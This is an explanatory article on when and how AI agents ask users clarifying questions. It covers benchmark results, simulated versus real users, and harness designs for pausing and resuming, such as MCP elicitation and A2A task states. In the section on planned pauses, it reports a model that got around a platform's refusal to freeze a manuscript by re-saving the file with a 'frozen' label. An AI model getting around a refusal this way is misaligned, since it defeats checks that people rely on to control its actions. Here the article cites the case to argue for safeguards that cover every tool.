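| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
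| MCP-Atlas, context | 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 12 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The effect is clearest for goals on MCP-Atlas. An early answer brought the agents almost back to their score with complete instructions, but most of the benefit was gone 30% of the way through the task, and none remained by 70%. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means after the first action, or the second in the longest tasks. The sample is small, and the drop from 0.78 to 0.50 represents a change from 14 pairs to 9.

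The paper's conclusion that answers about missing inputs keep their value through about half of the task is harder to support. On MCP-Atlas, when inputs were missing, complete instructions raised the score by 0.24 over no answer. An answer given 30% or 50% of the way through the task recovered only 0.03 of that gap, or about an eighth, while an answer about a missing goal at 30% recovered a quarter of the corresponding gap. On SWE-Bench Pro, both kinds of answer remained useful throughout the task. So there is decent evidence for asking early, but not for setting different deadlines for questions about goals and inputs.

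The abstract also states that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking, whatever kind of information is missing, but the table contradicts this. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers beat no answer for all four kinds of missing information. For constraints, agents scored 0.68 with an answer 90% of the way through the task and 0.56 without one, and the body of the paper also reports that late answers help in this case. For inputs on MCP-Atlas, the score with an answer at 90% did fall below the no-answer baseline, but by only about two pairs out of 28. An agent that discovers late that information is missing should therefore usually still ask, provided it can still change its work.

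On SWE-Bench Pro, some tasks took only one action with complete instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same point, which flattens the curves. Several scores are also higher than those with complete instructions. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to small samples and to a separate message standing out more than the same fact in a long prompt. On TheAgentCompany, the agents solved at most 29% of any group of tasks even with complete instructions, too few to show much about timing. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the only significant benefits were for outcome-critical gaps in goals and constraints, and only when the message arrived within the first 30% of the task.

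Agents also waste work when answers come late. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that didn't appear in runs with complete instructions rose from 0% to 21.7% as the answer came later. This is an upper limit on the waste, because it counts a database search as wasted even if the agent learned something useful from it.

### When the models asked by themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Most first questions came between a quarter and halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal.

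The prompt warned the agents that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, so their questions weren't entirely spontaneous, and Gemini's silence is more striking. Every task had something missing, so GPT-5.2 didn't obviously ask too much by asking in half of the sessions, although Gulati and colleagues call it an over-clarifier. Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. Claude may have asked better questions, or it may just have been better at the tasks. These figures probably don't describe current agents, because all three models are now old and Trinh and colleagues found that timing also depends on the harness.

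### Choosing the moment

Together with the results on noticing gaps, these experiments support a rough procedure. The agent should settle the goal first, before any work that depends on it. If a user asks for an overview of their subscription spending, the agent should find out whether they want a short message or a spreadsheet before it starts making either.

When an input is missing, the agent should check the available data before asking about it. Many gaps show up only in the data, as in HiL-Bench's database tasks. Checking first also helps the agent ask a better question, since it can't offer the user three plans to choose from until it has listed them. But the search should be short, because answers about inputs quickly lost value on MCP-Atlas as the task went on.

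An agent should ask, at the latest, just before the first action that depends on the answer. For "Cancel my subscription", that action is the call that ends or pauses a plan. In a longer task, it can come much earlier. Gulati and colleagues describe an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters rather than calendar quarters. Each of those actions may be easy to reverse, but the agent should have asked before the first one that used the dates.

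If several questions are ready at about the same time, the agent should put them in one message so the user has to stop only once. None of these experiments compares grouped questions with separate ones, so this advice is inferred from how disruptive interruptions are. The agent shouldn't delay an urgent question in case another comes up later.

An agent with other work to do has more reason to ask immediately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which an agent can search its records, continue with unrelated work, or send a question to a person who is only sometimes available. In one example, the person is available half the time, and the model assigns a penalty of 1 each to a period of delay, sending a question and answering it, and 0.1 to a search. If the chance that the records contain the answer is between 42% and 52.5%, an agent with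 nothing else to do should search first, but an agent with one unit of other work should ask immediately and do that work while the person answers.

If the person turns out to be unavailable, the second agent should search while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In this example, with a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, the option to withdraw the question lowers the expected loss only from 3.60 to 3.55. The range of probabilities is also narrow, but the principle holds more widely. When the researchers allowed repeated searches, one more unit of other work increased the expected number of answers from the person in at least 88% of the settings they examined. The model assumes that answers and successful searches are always correct.

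In the subscription example, the agent would list the plans, send one message asking which plan the user means and whether to pause or end it, and fetch last month's invoice while it waits.

### Questions that people can answer

Asking at the right time doesn't help if the user can't answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing facts in software bug reports matter most, and which ones the reporter could supply. They sorted the gaps in 112 vague reports into six categories, such as error information, expected behaviour and software versions. They then had GPT-5 rewrite complete reports without some of these categories. An agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs when given the complete reports and 23.7% when given the incomplete ones.

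To estimate how much each category mattered, they trained models to predict success from which categories were present, then calculated each category's Shapley value. A Shapley value measures how much one input changes a prediction, averaged over the possible combinations of the other inputs. Error information, such as the exact message or the place where the program crashed, had the highest value (0.183). Details of how to implement the fix came next (0.098), ahead of the expected behaviour (0.057).

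The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only a tentative guide. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people most often omit isn't the most important, but their figures conflict. The text says expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the vague reports and error information from 33%, while the table reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most important category and the one most often missing.

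They next compared questions that the complete report could answer with questions that it couldn't. Four traits were more common among the answerable ones:

| Trait | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for something the user can see or share | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Asks for an exact value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
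| Asks for as little as possible | A ten-line script that shows the problem | A description of the whole architecture |
| Asks for something the user can do | Run a test and share its output | Predict what would happen after a redesign |

The differences between the two groups were small, and a report doesn't fully show what its writer knows or is willing to do. Someone may know their Python version without having mentioned it, and may not want to write a ten-line script. But the advice also applies outside software. A customer can say whether they want to keep their photos, but probably doesn't know which cancellation code the billing system needs.

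### Why more questions stop helping

In the same study, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and users could answer a smaller share of them. In a test on 250 reports, the agent repaired 22.4% of the bugs without questions and 41.6% with complete reports. GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per report, and the agent repaired 35.6%. A much smaller model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues had trained for the purpose asked 3.0, and the agent repaired 36.8%. That difference is only three reports, so the smaller model's real advantage is that it asked about two fewer questions per report.

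The smaller model asked about errors in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. When given a report about stray spaces in a PDF, it first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked about typesetting details that most users wouldn't know.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. When they trained the agent without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%. Something besides answerability must explain much of that drop, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano reached 29.6% success with the same 34% share.

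*From Questions to Decisions* tests more directly whether agents ask about facts that matter. In this November 2026 study, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and assigning nurses. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. A program that finds optimal plans calculates how much each fact matters:

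regret = the smallest achievable value of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. If the same plan is best whether or not a fact is true, the regret is 0 and the agent doesn't need to ask about it. In one task, van 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best route, while van 2's 10:40 deadline sounds just as important but doesn't affect it. Many of the tasks pair a relevant fact with a similar irrelevant one, so an agent that asks about everything will learn as many irrelevant facts as relevant ones.

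The agents only weakly favored the relevant facts. GPT-6.1 Sol learned 52% of the relevant facts and 41% of the twins before submitting its first plan. On 17 of the largest tasks, it asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. Overall, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. Its average loss was 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it had all the facts from the start, so planning was not the main problem.

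The benchmark is stricter than most conversations because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. Asking "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, though a real dispatcher might mention a van that has to be back by ten. An agent could also use the optimisation program to check which possible answers would change its plan, and ask about those first. Tang and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it.

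### Real users and simulated ones

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user with the same notes and rules left out the fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans. The participants were role-playing, and the rule about specific questions may have made them hold back, but the simulated user had that rule too.

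This matters for any agent that acts first and relies on the user to correct it. Suppose the agent ends the music plan and the user replies "No, not that one." The user could mean either the storage or the news plan, so the agent has to ask again. In the earlier example of a stated assumption (80% sure, with 90% of users noticing a mistake), a correction took 4 minutes. If 43% of corrections also need a two-minute question, the expected time lost rises from 1.4 to about 1.6 minutes, which is still less than the 2 minutes for asking first. After a rejection, the agent should ask about a specific detail instead of trying its next guess.

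The difference in replies affected the scores less than one might expect. The same planning agent's first plan was impossible in 48.5% of runs with the ordinary simulated user and 32.9% with people. After revisions, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%. Tang and colleagues then built a simulated user that withheld the correcting fact about as often as people did (48%). On 24 tasks, it led to 20 optimal final plans, against 17 with the ordinary simulated user, but also to one more impossible plan.

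Customer service tests show a larger gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to be more cooperative and give more information at the start. For example, a person might write only that they need help with a return, while a simulated user might also give a full name, email address and order number. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

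An agent's measured success also depends on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), it ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% on shop tasks. The paper also compares simulated customers with people on 18 tasks, chosen so that the simulated success rate averaged 50%. With participants from the United States, the average was 45.2%. Simulated success rates seemed too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones. Part of that pattern is probably chance, since a task that failed in all five simulated runs may well succeed on the next attempt, whether the user is simulated or real. Among the U.S. participants, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

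Simulated users for coding agents have similar limits. *TellOnce* (2026) compares simulated corrections with 357 real ones by five AI researchers. The simulated user identified the preference behind the correction in about two thirds of cases.

The gains from asking reported in the earlier sections therefore mostly show the value of a good answer, because the simulated users knew the answer and gave it willingly. Real users will sometimes give partial answers, so the gains in practice are probably smaller. Results that depend on users explaining a mistake, such as REVOIR's saving when it answered first and took corrections, need the most caution.

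Comparisons between agents with the same simulated user are more useful, though the agents could still rank differently with real people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. For a subscription agent, that set should include tasks where customers reply "the one I don't use" or "no, the other one".

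### Rewriting a bad question

An agent that has received "Cancel my subscription" might ask:

> Please provide more details about your cancellation, including the plan ID and the required service configuration.

The user probably doesn't know the plan ID, and the agent can look it up. "More details" is too vague, and "service configuration" is an unclear way to describe a simple choice between pausing and ending the plan. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives its question-writing model instructions that would prevent some of these faults: ask one concise question about what the user wants, don't ask for data that the tools can retrieve, and don't repeat earlier questions.

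The limit of one question is too strict when two short choices are ready together. After listing the plans and reading the user's support ticket, the agent could write:

> **Which plan do you want to cancel?**
> - Music (recommended, because you wrote to us about its price last week). You would lose your saved playlists.
> - Storage. You would lose access to your files, including your photos.
> - News. You would lose access to the archive.
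>
> **Should I end it or pause it?**
> - End it (recommended, because you wrote "cancel"). Payments stop for good.
> - Pause it. Your data stays, and payments restart after three months.
>
> You can also tell me if you want something else. I haven't changed anything yet.

The consequences in this example are invented, and a real agent would need to get them from the provider's rules. It helps to include them because they can reveal a constraint the user never mentioned. Someone who sees that ending the storage plan affects their photos can choose to pause the plan or ask for a copy of the photos first. Agents rarely asked about missing constraints in AM-Bench, so they can't rely on noticing these constraints themselves.

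Two short choices are also easier to read than a list of all six combinations. The last line lets the user give an answer the agent didn't list, such as moving to a cheaper music plan.

A user in a hurry may accept the recommended choice without reading the rest, so the agent should give its reason for recommending it, as it does here with the complaint about the price. If it has no evidence favoring a choice, the agent should not recommend one. Without the support ticket, for example, "Music (recommended)" would be a random guess presented as advice.

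## Building the pause as an ordinary step of the agent

A good question only helps if the harness can show it to the user and wait for the reply. The user may answer hours later, from another device, after the server has restarted. The agent's ability to continue then depends on whether its developers built the question as a planned step or left it to the error handling.

### When a question counts as an error

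Suppose the tool that ends a plan returns an ordinary error when the call doesn't specify which plan to end. Many programs retry failed calls automatically, because problems such as a dropped connection often go away by themselves. Retrying doesn't supply the missing plan, so every retry fails unless the model guesses one. When the retries run out, the program may abandon the run and lose finished work, such as the list of plans and a copy of last month's invoice. The task then appears as a failure in the provider's statistics, even though the agent only needed a short answer from the user.

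If an agent reports a pause as a failure, the user may also be unable to answer it. The Agent2Agent (A2A) standard, which lets one agent hand a task to another, treats "failed" as a final state. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that a client gets an error if it sends another message to a task in a final state, so it couldn't deliver the user's answer. Corti's REST interface reports a missing login as a failed task, and Corti uses the same state when it rejects a task because the customer has run out of credits. A program that reads only the state can't tell which of these tasks would continue if the user logged in.

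With a planned pause, the harness stores the finished work with the question, so the run can continue from there, even on another machine. Developers can test the pause by loading a saved one, submitting an answer and checking what happens next, without first getting a model to ask a question. They can also measure how many runs are waiting, how long users take to answer, and how often an answer leads to a finished task.

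A planned pause can use a programming language's exceptions. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents as graphs of connected steps, stops a step by raising a special exception. According to *LangGraph 中断恢复机制*, a blog post that examines its source code, the part of LangGraph that retries failed steps doesn't retry a step stopped this way. The official Ruby toolkit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), described in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, also passes a question to the calling program as an exception, although the protocol treats the question as a normal result. If that program logs every exception and tries again, it will handle the question as an error.

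### One pause from start to finish

A user writes "Cancel my subscription". The model calls the tool that lists the user's plans and gets back three plans, for music, storage and news. It then calls a tool named "ask_user", with the question and the possible answers as parameters. This call has an ID, like every tool call, but the tool has no code to run. The harness saves the conversation with the unanswered call at the end, marks the run as waiting, shows the question to the user and stops.

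At 13:00, the user picks "storage" and "pause it". The harness loads the saved run and checks that it is still waiting, that the answer has the ID of the open call, and that the user chose from the options offered. It then adds the answer to the conversation as the result of the ask-user call, just as it added the list of plans, and queries the model again. The model now has both missing values and calls the tool that changes a plan.

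In simplified code, with one tool call at a time, the harness works like this:

```
run(id):
    state = load(id)
    loop:
        reply = model(state.history)
        add reply to state.history
        if reply is a message for the user:
            state.status = "completed"
            save(state)
            return reply
        if reply calls ask_user:
            state.status = "waiting"
            state.pending = reply.call
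            save(state)
            return reply.call.question
        add run_tool(reply.call) to state.history
        save(state)

answer(id, call_id, value):
    state = load(id)
    if state.status is not "waiting" or call_id is not state.pending.id:
        reject the answer
    if value is not valid:
        return state.pending.question
    add result(call_id, value) to state.history
    state.status = "working"
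    save(state)
    run(id)
```

The run moves between a small number of states:

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The model calls the ask-user tool | Waiting |
| Working | The model writes its final message | Completed |
| Working | Something breaks and the harness can't recover | Failed |
| Waiting | A valid answer arrives | Working |
| Waiting | An invalid answer arrives | Waiting |
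| Waiting | The user withdraws the request | Cancelled |

A real system also needs a rule for questions that nobody answers. It also has to check the status and change it to "working" in one atomic operation, or a user who clicks twice could start two runs.

Even after the user gives a valid answer, the model can take the wrong action, because it still writes the next tool call. For example, it could pause the music plan after the user chose storage. Trigger.dev, a platform for running agents and background jobs, recommends three separate tools for this. The first searches and saves the candidates, the second has no code and collects the user's choice, and the third carries out the action. Before the third tool acts, the server checks that the requested item matches the user's choice and belongs to the saved search. The check uses fixed IDs because two items may have the same name. If the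 user chose "None of these", the server blocks the action.

Trigger.dev's documentation warns that a tool's description alone can't enforce the choice. Even when software refuses an action, a model may get around the refusal, as *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon team, 2026) shows. The team's research platform rejected a model's attempt to freeze a manuscript, which would have locked it against changes. The model then saved the file again with a label that marked it as frozen. A subscription agent could get around a pause in the same way if it had a second tool that can end plans, so the check has to cover every tool that can change a plan.

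### What it costs to wait

Waiting doesn't have to use much computing time. On Trigger.dev, a run stays active for 30 seconds by default after the agent asks a question, in case the user replies at once. It then suspends and releases its computing resources. After an hour without a message, the run ends, but the conversation remains in storage. A later answer starts a new run from that conversation, and the user wouldn't notice the difference.

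The saved conversation may also contain personal data, which the provider has to protect and eventually delete. If the developers rename a tool at noon, the new version of the software still has to be able to load a run that the old version saved at 9:00. The account may have changed while the run was waiting, so the agent should check that the storage plan is still active before pausing it.

If the user reloads the page, the interface should show the same question with the same options, and it should disable the buttons once the user has sent an answer. To detect a pause, the program has to look for an unanswered tool call as well as check why the turn stopped. The library that Trigger.dev builds on gives "tool-calls" as the reason when a turn ends with a question, but it can give the same reason when a turn has used up its allowance of steps.

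In *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph*, Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) advise against this machinery for a single prompt or a short chain of tool calls. If a person gives approval outside the system and the run never resumes, they suggest an ordinary ticket queue. But if the run has to continue, it needs saved state. In one example, a policy assistant pauses for a human reviewer when someone asks whether a company can dismiss an employee immediately for expense fraud. Without the component that saves its state, the assistant can't finish the case after the pause.

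### Three designs

The example above uses an ask-user tool with no code of its own. Trigger.dev and Genkit both support this design, and it is probably the easiest to add to an existing agent, since the model can already call tools. But it works only if the model detects that something is missing.

An older tutorial, LangChain's *How to wait for user input using interrupt*, builds an ask-user tool in LangGraph but contains another mistake. The model calls the tool with the question "Where are you located?", but the program doesn't display this text and instead shows the user a fixed prompt, "Please provide your location:". Both ask for the same information, so the agent can still look up the weather. A subscription agent built from the same code would also ask for the user's location, whatever question the model had written.

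An interrupt is a pause that ordinary code triggers in the middle of a step. The tool that ends plans could count the plans on the account and, if there are several, pause so the user can choose one. The pause then doesn't depend on the model detecting the ambiguity. In Genkit's example, a tool for running shell commands interrupts when a command looks risky and nobody has approved it. Strands Agents, another agent toolkit, also allows interrupts in a hook, a function that the harness runs before each tool call (*Interrupts*). Developers can use a hook to guard a tool whose code they can't change.

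When a model makes several tool calls at once, Strands Agents pauses only the interrupted ones and runs the rest. If the model calls "end plan" and "send confirmation email" together, the user could receive a confirmation while the agent is still asking which plan to end. To prevent this, the developer has to make the email wait for the result of the cancellation.

With a typed output, the model has to return one of two kinds of object, a finished result or a question. In the requirements-analysis example in aifred-toolkit's *LLM-Human-LLM Interrogation*, a result contains a verdict and a confidence level, and a question contains its text, optional choices and some context for the user. The program checks which it received, then either returns the result to the caller or asks the user the question and sends the answer back to the model as the next user message.

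This makes the decision to ask explicit and easy to test, but it doesn't save anything by itself. In aifred-toolkit's example, the conversation exists only in the memory of the running program, so a restart while the user is thinking would lose it. The loop doesn't limit the number of questions. If the user closes the dialog, the example returns the status "error", although nothing has gone wrong.

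| Design | What triggers the question | How the answer returns | What runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-user tool | The model | As the tool's result | The model |
| Interrupt | Code inside a step or before a tool call | As the value of the interrupt call | The step or hook, usually from its start |
| Typed output | The model | As a new user message | The model |

An agent can combine an ask-user tool with an interrupt before the tool that ends plans. The ask-user tool handles the gaps the model notices, and the interrupt catches some of those the model misses.

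### Code that runs twice

Most toolkits don't freeze the program in the middle of a line at an interrupt and continue from there, although it looks as if they do. According to LangChain's current documentation for LangGraph, the interrupted step restarts from its beginning, and any code before the interrupt runs again. When the program reaches the interrupt call again, the call returns the user's answer instead of stopping. In Strands Agents, the call also returns the answer the second time it runs.

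Suppose one step refunds the current month, asks the user whether to end or pause the plan, and then makes the change. When the user answers, the step restarts and sends a second refund. If the step asked two questions, one after the other, the user would get three refunds.

The simplest fix is to put reads before the question and leave writes, such as refunds, emails and cancellations, until after the last question in the step. Looking up the list of plans twice does no harm, and after a four-hour wait a fresh list is better than the old one.

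Sometimes the agent has to do the work before it asks, because the user needs to check the result. Developers in a LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, complain that they have to split each such step in two, with the work in one step and the question in the next. They call this "ceremony forced by the runtime". They also found an internal marker that shows whether a step is resuming, but it turns on after ordinary retries too, so it doesn't reliably show that the user has answered. Splitting the step takes more work, but LangGraph then saves the result of the finished step and doesn't repeat it.

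Another safeguard is an idempotency key, a unique label on a request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and ignore it. Trigger.dev recommends using the ID of the tool call in which the user made the choice as the key. If the model calls the action again after one answer, both calls have the same key and the service carries out only one. This also helps if the server crashes after pausing the plan but before recording that it did so, which the simplified code above doesn't handle.

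Genkit lets the developer choose whether the tool runs again after the pause. With "respond", the user's answer becomes the tool's result and the tool doesn't run. With "restart", the tool runs again with its original input, which is useful if the tool needs a new login or a fresh check of the account. Genkit compares either kind of reply with the saved history and rejects a restart whose input has changed, so a tampered reply can't turn an approved command into a different one.

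A repeated step may instead have too little information. According to CloudWeGo's *Eino*, a manual for another agent toolkit, versions before 0.7.0 reran an interrupted step with an empty input, so a developer who wanted the original input had to save it separately.

### Pauses in the Model Context Protocol

A provider may offer its subscription tools to agents built by other companies, so the program that needs the answer and the program that can reach the user have different owners. The two programs need a common way to represent a pause. In MCP, the program that offers tools is the server, the agent's side is the client, and a server's request for information from the user is called an elicitation.

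MCP changed how elicitation works in its version of 28 July 2026. Previously, the server sent its question while the original tool call stayed active, as Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describes. This required an open connection, which is hard to keep up for hours or across many servers. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), ends the call instead:

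1. The client calls the provider's cancellation tool.
2. The server returns a result of the type "input_required", with a form that asks which plan to change. It can include a "requestState", a text in which it records whatever it will need later.
3. The client shows the form to the user and collects the answer.
4. The client makes the original call again, with the answer and an exact copy of the requestState.
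5. The server now has both and completes the change.

The server doesn't have to store anything between the two calls, and a different machine can handle the second one. If part of the answer is missing, the specification recommends that the server ask for it again instead of returning an error. The server can't assume that the client will make the second call.

In the protocol, the pause is a typed output because a tool returns either a result or a request for more input. But the tool also runs again from the start, so the advice to put reads before the question and writes after it applies here too.

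The same mechanism also works for approval requests. In the Model Context Protocol's (2026) announcement of the new version, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says the company's tools will be able to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, or check with the user before a query deletes data. Elicitation was difficult under the old design because Supabase's server doesn't keep state between calls.

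Because the requestState passes through the client, someone could alter it. The specification requires the server to treat it as input from an attacker and to verify it whenever it affects permissions or what the tool does. The server should also record whose request it was, which call it belongs to and when it expires. These checks don't stop a user from sending the same valid answer twice, so a server that issues refunds has to keep a record of which answers it has already used.

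The official Python toolkit does much of this automatically, but its default settings suit short waits. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the toolkit encrypts the requestState and accepts it for 600 seconds. If the user answered after four hours, the toolkit would reject the answer and the client would have to start the exchange again. By default, the encryption key is also lost when the server restarts, and other servers don't have it. Developers can set a longer limit and a shared key, and they need both if they expect people to answer when they have time.

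When a tool declares its questions through the toolkit, the toolkit also ties each answer to the exact question the user saw. If the developers reword the question before the answer arrives, the server asks again so that it doesn't apply a "yes" to something the user never read. But a question that includes a changing value, such as "Your storage plan holds 3,412 files. End it?", looks new whenever the number changes. If the number kept changing, the server would keep asking until the client gave up, by default after ten rounds.

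The toolkit's client normally handles these rounds itself and returns only the final result, so the question and answer may never reach the model. The cancellation tool should name the plan in its result ("Paused: storage"), or the model will lack the information it needs to reply to the user.

### Pauses in Agent2Agent

A2A handles the wait differently because it connects agents rather than tools. Version 1.0 of the standard, which became final in March 2026, gives every task an ID and one of nine states. Four of them end the task: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. Another three are submitted, working and a placeholder for an unspecified state. The other two, "input required" and "authentication required", are interrupted states, in which the task stays open and a reply can continue it.

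When the remote agent needs an answer, it changes the task's state to "input required" and sends its question. The client continues the task by sending the answer with the same task ID. Ghumare's sample client discards the ID only when a task reaches a final state, so the user's next message goes to the waiting task.

A client can learn about the question in several ways. By default, the call that sends a message returns only when the task reaches a final or interrupted state, and the connection may not stay open that long. The client can instead ask for an immediate reply and check the task periodically, receive updates over an open connection, or have the remote agent send a notification to a web address.

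A2A differs from MCP mainly in where the unfinished work is kept. An MCP server can put what it needs into the requestState and keep no record of the call, while an A2A agent has to store the task until someone answers or cancels it. Storing the task is more practical for an agent that has already done an hour of research. MCP also has an optional extension for long tasks that works more like A2A. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the client checks on such a task by polling and can send it further input.

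### Questions from a sub-agent

Suppose a support agent talks to the user and hands a cancellation request to a billing agent. The billing agent finds three plans and pauses its task to ask which one to cancel. It has no contact with the user, so the question has to go to the support agent, which can answer it or pass it on to the user.

The support agent should first check whether it already has the answer. Sub-agents often see only the instructions that their parent wrote for them, and the user may have written "the music one" two messages before the handover. If the support agent doesn't have the answer, it has to ask the user. If it guesses instead, the billing agent receives the guess as an answer, with no sign that it was a guess. Sending each answer with its source can reduce this risk, because the billing agent can then check whether the answer came from the user.

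Both agents are now waiting, the billing agent for an answer and the support agent for the billing agent. Each needs its own saved state, and the support agent has to record which of its questions belongs to which billing task. In EMQX's *User Story 08*, a guide for developers of A2A software, the parent agent resumes the same task once the user has replied. If the support agent's harness treats the pause as a failed tool call, it may start the cancellation again with another agent.

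AG2, the agent toolkit described in *Advanced*, automates this exchange for A2A. When a remote agent needs input, AG2 calls a local function to get an answer and then continues the same turn. The example in its documentation reads the answer from the keyboard, so the local program has to keep running until the user types something. Strands Agents can save the pause so that the user can answer in a later session. An interrupt anywhere in a team of agents returns to the calling program with the status "interrupted". But Strands handles elicitations from MCP servers through a separate function, so questions that start in an MCP tool aren't returned or saved this way.

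Several sub-agents may also ask at once. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal agents that sends all questions through one component, the PermissionBridge. This component gives each request an ID when the agent pauses and uses it to return the reply to the agent that asked. The user can reply in a chat app or on a web page.

The PermissionBridge handles both approval requests and clarifying questions. The user can approve, deny or change a proposed call, while the answer to a question comes back as a tool result. Both use the same procedure for pausing and resuming, which saves work, and differ only in what the user sees. But the program must record which kind of request it sent, because an answer to a question isn't permission to act.

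SemaClaw requires permission for every call to an external tool, such as a file operation or a service the user has installed, but not for calls to internal tools. It keeps the session live while the agent waits, and any user activity extends the session. Zhu and colleagues describe this design but don't report how often users have to respond or whether the agent resumes correctly after a pause.

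### Clarification as an action in a plan

In all these systems, a model or a developer still has to decide where a pause belongs. Suresh Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, have a program work it out from a description of each tool. The description lists preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the tool can run, and effects, which are facts that hold afterwards. Asking the user is one more action in the same format:

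| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the goal | The goal is ambiguous | The goal is specified |
| Ask about an item | An item is missing | The item is identified |
| Ask for permission | Permission is missing | Permission is confirmed |

The system first has a model propose several possible goals, each with a confidence score. If the best score is too low, or too close to the second best, the agent can only ask the user. Otherwise, the system finds the shortest series of tools that reaches the goal and offers the agent only the next one. For "Cancel my subscription", the agent can't call the tool that ends plans until the plan is identified and the goal is specified, because the system doesn't offer the tool before then.

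Suresh Babu and Shukla tested this with seven models on 120 tasks. The agents succeeded in 97.0% of runs, compared with 80.1% when the system always accepted the most likely goal. The share of runs in which an agent correctly carried out the wrong goal fell from 19.4% to 2.5%.

Nearly all of the gain came from ambiguous goals such as "handle my dentist appointment", where success rose from 52.9% to 97.5%. When only a value was missing, such as the file to share, success was 99.5% without the extra check and 98.6% with it, because the preconditions alone were enough to make the agent ask. A developer whose users mostly leave out values may therefore get most of the benefit by listing preconditions, without adding a model that ranks goals.

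The benefit also depends on the model. With all 32 tools available and no help from the system, Claude Opus 4.8 already succeeded on 97.5% of tasks. The full method raised this to 100%, a gain of three tasks. Opus fell to 88.3% with the version that always accepts the most likely goal, so restricting a capable model to the tools for a wrongly inferred goal is evidently worse than not restricting it.

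However, the agent asked a needless question in 16.8% of runs where the request was clear. The tasks were also artificial. The possible goals came from a fixed list, the tools were mock-ups, and asking about a missing detail always resolved it. A real customer might want something that isn't on the list, or give an unclear answer.

### Fixed pauses in an engineering workflow

When the steps of a job are always the same, developers can decide in advance where the agent should pause. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a system that estimates how likely a structure is to fail. The user describes a problem in ordinary language, such as a steel column under load. Language models turn the description into a specification, choose a type of method and write the code, and a separate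 program does the calculation.

The workflow can pause at four points:

- If the specification is incomplete or ambiguous, the system asks for the missing items.
- After a model recommends a type of method, the user confirms it or picks another.
- If the user confirms the advanced type, they choose a specific method from it.
- After a first calculation with a fast approximate method, the system offers one refinement.

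Only the first of these is a clarifying question in the narrow sense. The model that writes the specification has instructions not to assume missing values, and the system also checks the model's output against a fixed format that requires a probability distribution, a mean and a standard deviation for each uncertain quantity. If the user gives the average load on the column but not how much it varies, the check finds the gap before any calculation starts. Like any schema check, it misses wrong values that fit the format.

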